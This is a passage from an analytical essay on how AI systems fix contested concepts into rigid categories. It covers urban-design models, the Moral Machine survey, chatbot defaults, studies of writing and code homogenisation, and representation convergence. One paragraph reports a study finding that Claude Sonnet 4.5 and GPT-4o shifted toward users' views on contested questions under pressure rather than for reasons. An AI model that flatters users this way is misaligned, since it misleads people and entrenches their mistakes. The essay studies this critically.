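Bowker and Star also write about South Africa under apartheid, where officials assigned everyone to a racial category that determined where they could live and whom they could marry. People could appeal to a board, which sometimes moved them to a different category but had no power to question the categories themselves.

Mushkani sees a much milder form of this problem in AI systems. He calls it ontological flattening and diagnoses it only when four conditions hold: the original concept is contested, or depends on its history or context; a system fixes it into a restricted category, measure or rule; disagreement and uncertainty disappear or are treated as noise; and the people affected have no real way to contest or revise the category, before or after its use.

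His main case is the Montreal project, which reduced 634 concepts to six criteria. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons covering 13,462 images, and used majority votes to choose one preferred image per pair for training. Majority voting gives a minority's views less weight than its share of the population. Suppose that a group of residents always disagrees with everyone else about a certain kind of design, and that three people chosen at random judge each pair. If the group's share of the population is $p$, its view wins with probability $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$. A group with 30% of the residents would supply 30% of the individual answers but win only 22% of the votes, and a group with 10% would win only 3%.

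The Montreal project clearly meets the first two conditions, but the other two are doubtful. The data set kept people's neutral answers, even if training compressed them, and residents helped choose the six criteria. Mushkani says only that a risk of compression remains, and acknowledges that people preferred the retrained model's images more often than the original's. He suggests training a separate score for each criterion and treating a neutral answer as a result to predict.

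In a companion project, 12 people rated 60 locations on 20 streets for inclusivity, and a model trained on their ratings scored about 45,000 street images. Participants had connected inclusivity with acceptance and belonging as well as with visible things, and Mushkani warns that the model can shift the concept towards what looks attractive. A resident who disputed a street's score would be disputing a judgment, based on images, about whether she belongs there.

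The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave a more general account of what people lose when the common set of concepts has a gap. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she describes Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted name for her reason for leaving, so she cited personal reasons, and the state refused her claim. A group of women who met to discuss her case came up with the term "sexual harassment". Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their own experience. It is an injustice, and not just bad luck, because people like Wood had little say in forming the shared concepts, which is part of why the gap exists.

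Chen's case differs slightly because Chen already has the concept and the city lacks it. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) argued that marginalised people commonly develop concepts for their experience that others decline to learn. Both cases count against a fixed common set of concepts, but they do not favour private ones. An assistant that understood Wood perfectly would not have got her the benefits, because the official who decided her claim needed to have the concept too.

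The Moral Machine shows how a survey can create such a gap. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should hit, and collected about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, sex, social status and the number of people at risk, so the researchers could compare how much weight people in different countries gave to each. Few other methods could have covered so many places. But the researchers could not have discovered a tenth factor, and visitors could not say that the car should ignore one of the nine. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people choose to treat both groups equally, most did so when the groups differed in features such as sex or social status. A German ethics commission had already said in 2017 that cars must not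 choose between people based on personal features such as age or sex.

### From a drawing of a tree to a model of a person

The Moral Machine's nine factors were published, so critics could object to them, but other systems rest on assumptions that nobody wrote down. Haghighi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree and got a trunk with symmetrical branches and no roots. When they said they were from Iran, the style changed but the parts of the tree stayed the same. A botanist interested in how trees exchange nutrients with fungi through their roots would find much of the subject missing. The researchers tried to change what the picture included by telling the model that everything in the world is connected.

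They also put 14 questions to four chatbots of the time: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard. When they asked what a human is, the answers started from a biological individual. The chatbots offered alternatives, such as humans as interconnected beings, only when the researchers asked for them. The chatbots also named individual Western schools of philosophy but grouped others under headings such as "Indigenous ontologies". Since the alternatives were evidently in the training data, adding more data might not change the default answer.

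Such assumptions become harder to override when developers build them into the software around a model. Generative Agents is a simulated town where a language model controls 25 characters. For every character, the software selects which memories to recall by how recent, relevant and important they are. The language model rates importance, and the developers' example is that breakfast should score low and a breakup high. Dreams never enter the characters' memory, although many traditions take dreams seriously. A user can change a character's surroundings, for example by setting the kitchen on fire, but this does not change the paragraph that defines who the character is.

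Haghighi and colleagues worry about "ontological harm", which occurs when systems narrow what people consider possible. Their exercises are evidence that chatbots have defaults, but not that those defaults cause harm. The chatbots are old, and the researchers asked each question only once, so some answers may have been due to chance. A default is also less worrying if users can change it by asking. But Ana would not ask a chatbot about the memory of a market if she had never thought of a square as having a memory.

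### Do people who use AI come to write and think alike?

If AI systems were narrowing people's concepts, the effect might be visible in what people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short texts in English, about half of them with suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 is identical. This result is less certain than it looks, because the test of the difference treats about 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, though only 118 people wrote them. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell Indian from American writers, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them.

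The fall was much larger for emails asking a boss for leave, from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. These emails contain few references to either culture, so the fall is mainly evidence that styles converged.

The essays about festivals bear more directly on concepts. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions often described religious rituals, such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their families. Those who had suggestions tended to write about lights, sweets and family gatherings. However, this comparison depends on how the researchers read the essays, and accepting a phrase about family gatherings doesn't mean that a writer has forgotten the goddess. The suggestions had no clear effect on which festival people chose. Christmas was always the first festival suggested, but the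 share of Indians who wrote about it rose only from 3 in 24 to 5 in 36.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) separates style from ideas more cleanly by studying computer code. Burtch compared 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that starts their random choices. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs with a seed used 42, a joke from a comic novel, up from about 42% when ChatGPT came out. Variable names and other wording also became more alike, but Burtch found no significant convergence in how contestants approached the problems.

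The lack of a significant change does not prove that approaches stayed equally varied. The margin of error on one of his two measures, the average distance between programs, is wide enough that approaches could have converged as fast as wording did. The other measure, which counts the independent ways in which programs differ, makes convergence that fast unlikely. Contests also reward people for doing something different, which ordinary work often does not.

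Burtch suggests that the choices people specify remain diverse, while those they leave to the AI converge. This seems plausible for the square too. If Chen asks a chatbot for a letter about the market, the chatbot will probably choose the tone but keep the subject Chen gave it. If Ana asks which design is best, she also lets the chatbot choose the criteria.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared peer reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to an AI conference. Each paper had one review that a detector attributed to a person and one that it attributed to a language model. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability, while the human reviews commented more often on clarity. A language model sorted the comments, which could have introduced errors. Both kinds of review used all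 these criteria, so the difference looks more like a change in the weight given to each criterion than a loss of criteria. It could still matter a great deal, because the detector attributed 21% of all the conference's reviews to AI.

In an experiment by the same researchers, people who relied heavily on a chatbot to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness were 69% more likely to stay neutral than people who wrote without one. But the heavy users had chosen to rely on it, and they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, which found that ChatGPT helped individuals write more creative stories but made the stories as a group less varied. These findings all concern what people produce with an assistant, and people could write more alike for years and still have all their old concepts when they work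 without one.

### Do capable learners end up with the same concepts?

A defender of one common set could argue that convergence is often good. Nobody would want a physics tutor to adopt the undergraduates' habit of grouping problems by whether they involve an inclined plane. If all capable learners eventually arrived at the same concepts, a common set would just get them there sooner.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for AI models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason is that fewer ways of representing the world will work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have fewer options. To test this, they gave images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each item $i$, they found the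 $k$ items that each model places closest to it, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and measured the average overlap:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

With $k=10$ and about a thousand pairs, better language models overlapped more with vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned how much this measure shows in *Back into Plato's Cave*, where they repeated the test with larger collections of images. For one pair of models, the overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 items, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 15 million items it fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models pick other vehicles as a car's nearest neighbours, but in a large one the vision model may pick cars in the same pose and the language model cars of the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.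 They also cite Tjandrasuwita and others (2025), who found that similarity depends on how much information the two kinds of data have in common.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more similar by chance, partly because researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. When they corrected for this by comparing the similarity scores with those for shuffled pairs, most of the convergence in the models' overall structure disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained.

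The hypothesis has survived in a weaker form. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that this correction can remove a trend, so convergence in overall structure remains an open question. They also attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to a stricter test, since matching ten neighbours out of millions requires much finer agreement than matching ten out of a thousand. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that newer models continue the original trend if the captions are clean and informative, but that image and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

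Even strong convergence would not show that the shared concepts are the right ones. Models may agree because they have similar designs and training data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models of different sizes were most alike in how they processed inputs and differed in the reasoning that followed. Untrained networks with random settings were even more alike than trained ones. For a related reason, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations.

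Overlap between neighbours can also hide differences that matter to people. The Menominee and European American fishers would count as agreeing on this measure because they grouped fish in similar ways, even though they explained the groups differently. Huh and colleagues acknowledge another limit: different senses may pick up different information. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour. Similarly, no photograph of the square would show that the city cleared a market there. The research gives some support to a common set of concepts for things like trees and lamps, but much less for "welcoming", because Ana and Ben could see the same square and still disagree about whether it is welcoming.

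### When a person's own concept is the problem

Suppose a resident calls a square unsafe whenever homeless people sit in it. An assistant that learned his concept accurately would recommend designs without benches and describe them as safe. The fault is in his concept of safety rather than in how much weight he gives it, because there is nothing wrong with caring about safety. Mushkani, who otherwise wants systems to be open to more concepts, says a public-space model should not use an idea of safety that treats the presence of marginalised people as a risk.

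Other concepts are merely confused. Some people think of "natural" remedies as harmless by definition, but foxglove is natural and can stop the heart. To answer such a person well, an assistant has to know what they mean by "natural", but it should not use their concept to decide which remedies to recommend. Systems can therefore learn a person's concepts without adopting them, and most objections to personalised concepts apply only to adopting them.

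Personalised concepts can also make disagreements harder to notice. If Ana and Ben both ask whether design A is welcoming, Ana's assistant will say yes and Ben's will say no, and each will go to the public meeting with a confident answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a chatbot that adapts to every user can look pluralistic across the population without pushing back on any individual. In a small test on contested questions, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view, and that the models' revisions scored poorly on whether they were based on reasons rather than pressure.

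In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues listed polarisation and the reinforcement of users' existing biases among the risks of personalised language models. They also listed benefits, such as greater autonomy for users and better service for people whose needs a general model doesn't meet. The risk of polarisation was a forecast, and it would be hard to test because people who choose different assistants probably disagreed already. The risk that a system repeats a user's mistake needs less evidence, because a system that adopts a mistaken concept will repeat the mistake by design.

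### Between the two policies

One compromise is to keep common categories but let people change them. Mushkani accepts a simplified category if its use is limited, its makers explain their reasons and record known dissent, and the people affected can seek a revision or appeal. The effect of an appeal depends on what people can challenge. If Chen can only object that design C deserves a higher score for inclusivity, the city need only recalculate the score, but if Chen can object that none of the six criteria covers a site's history, the city may have to add a seventh. Mushkani also points out that a workshop lets residents speak but gives them no authority unless someone has to act on what they say or at least respond to it.

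The concept of an accessible crossing, for example, improved in this way. Kerb ramps let wheelchair users cross the road, but they removed the edge that blind people had used to find where the road began, so many cities added textured paving. The shared concept now includes this feature, which the first designers had missed, and everyone can rely on it. They could not if each pedestrian had a private definition.

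Revising the criteria requires meetings that take up residents' time, often without pay, and Mushkani warns that repeated consultation wears people out. A new criterion also makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones, unless the city rates some of the old squares again. Some proposals will deserve rejection, like the idea that homeless people make a square unsafe. Mushkani wants the city to say what it excluded and why, name who decided, and allow an appeal. He has turned these ideas into a checklist for auditing AI systems, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions.

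Another compromise is to personalise only where the risk is low. Kirk and colleagues propose three levels, in which the law sets limits for everyone, companies may add their own, and users can adjust what remains. Movva and colleagues followed a similar principle when they personalised only people's preference for lists or paragraphs. This avoids most of the harm but also gives up most of the benefit, because Chen's complaint was not about formatting. The risk also depends on what the system is for. A mistaken profile of Ben does little damage when it is used to suggest somewhere to eat lunch, and much more when it is used to predict his vote.

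A third possibility is to show people more than one way of looking at a question. This draws on Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal that chatbots should state the limits of any view they express and point out when other reasonable views conflict with it. Ana's assistant could tell her that design A has the most shade, that some residents find it forbidding because the trees block the view, and that others object to losing the market site. This would leave her concepts unchanged but let her add others, including ones she would not have known to ask about. Choosing which views to include is difficult, because people won't read a long list. A language model asked to invent them might produce something as vague as "Indigenous ontologies", so the assistant would do better to draw on statements residents wrote themselves.

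These compromises suit different decisions. When Ana picks a bench for lunch, her own concepts can decide, because the choice affects hardly anyone else. When the city builds a square, it needs common categories that residents can challenge, and it should show them several views before they vote. Private choices are harder to handle when they add up. If thousands of assistants steer people away from dimly lit squares, each may be serving its user well, but the squares will empty and become less safe for anyone who still has to cross them. Burtch makes a similar point about code, where a suggestion that is harmless to one programmer can create a shared weakness once everyone accepts it. The city may therefore have to limit some personal features that seem harmless for any single user.
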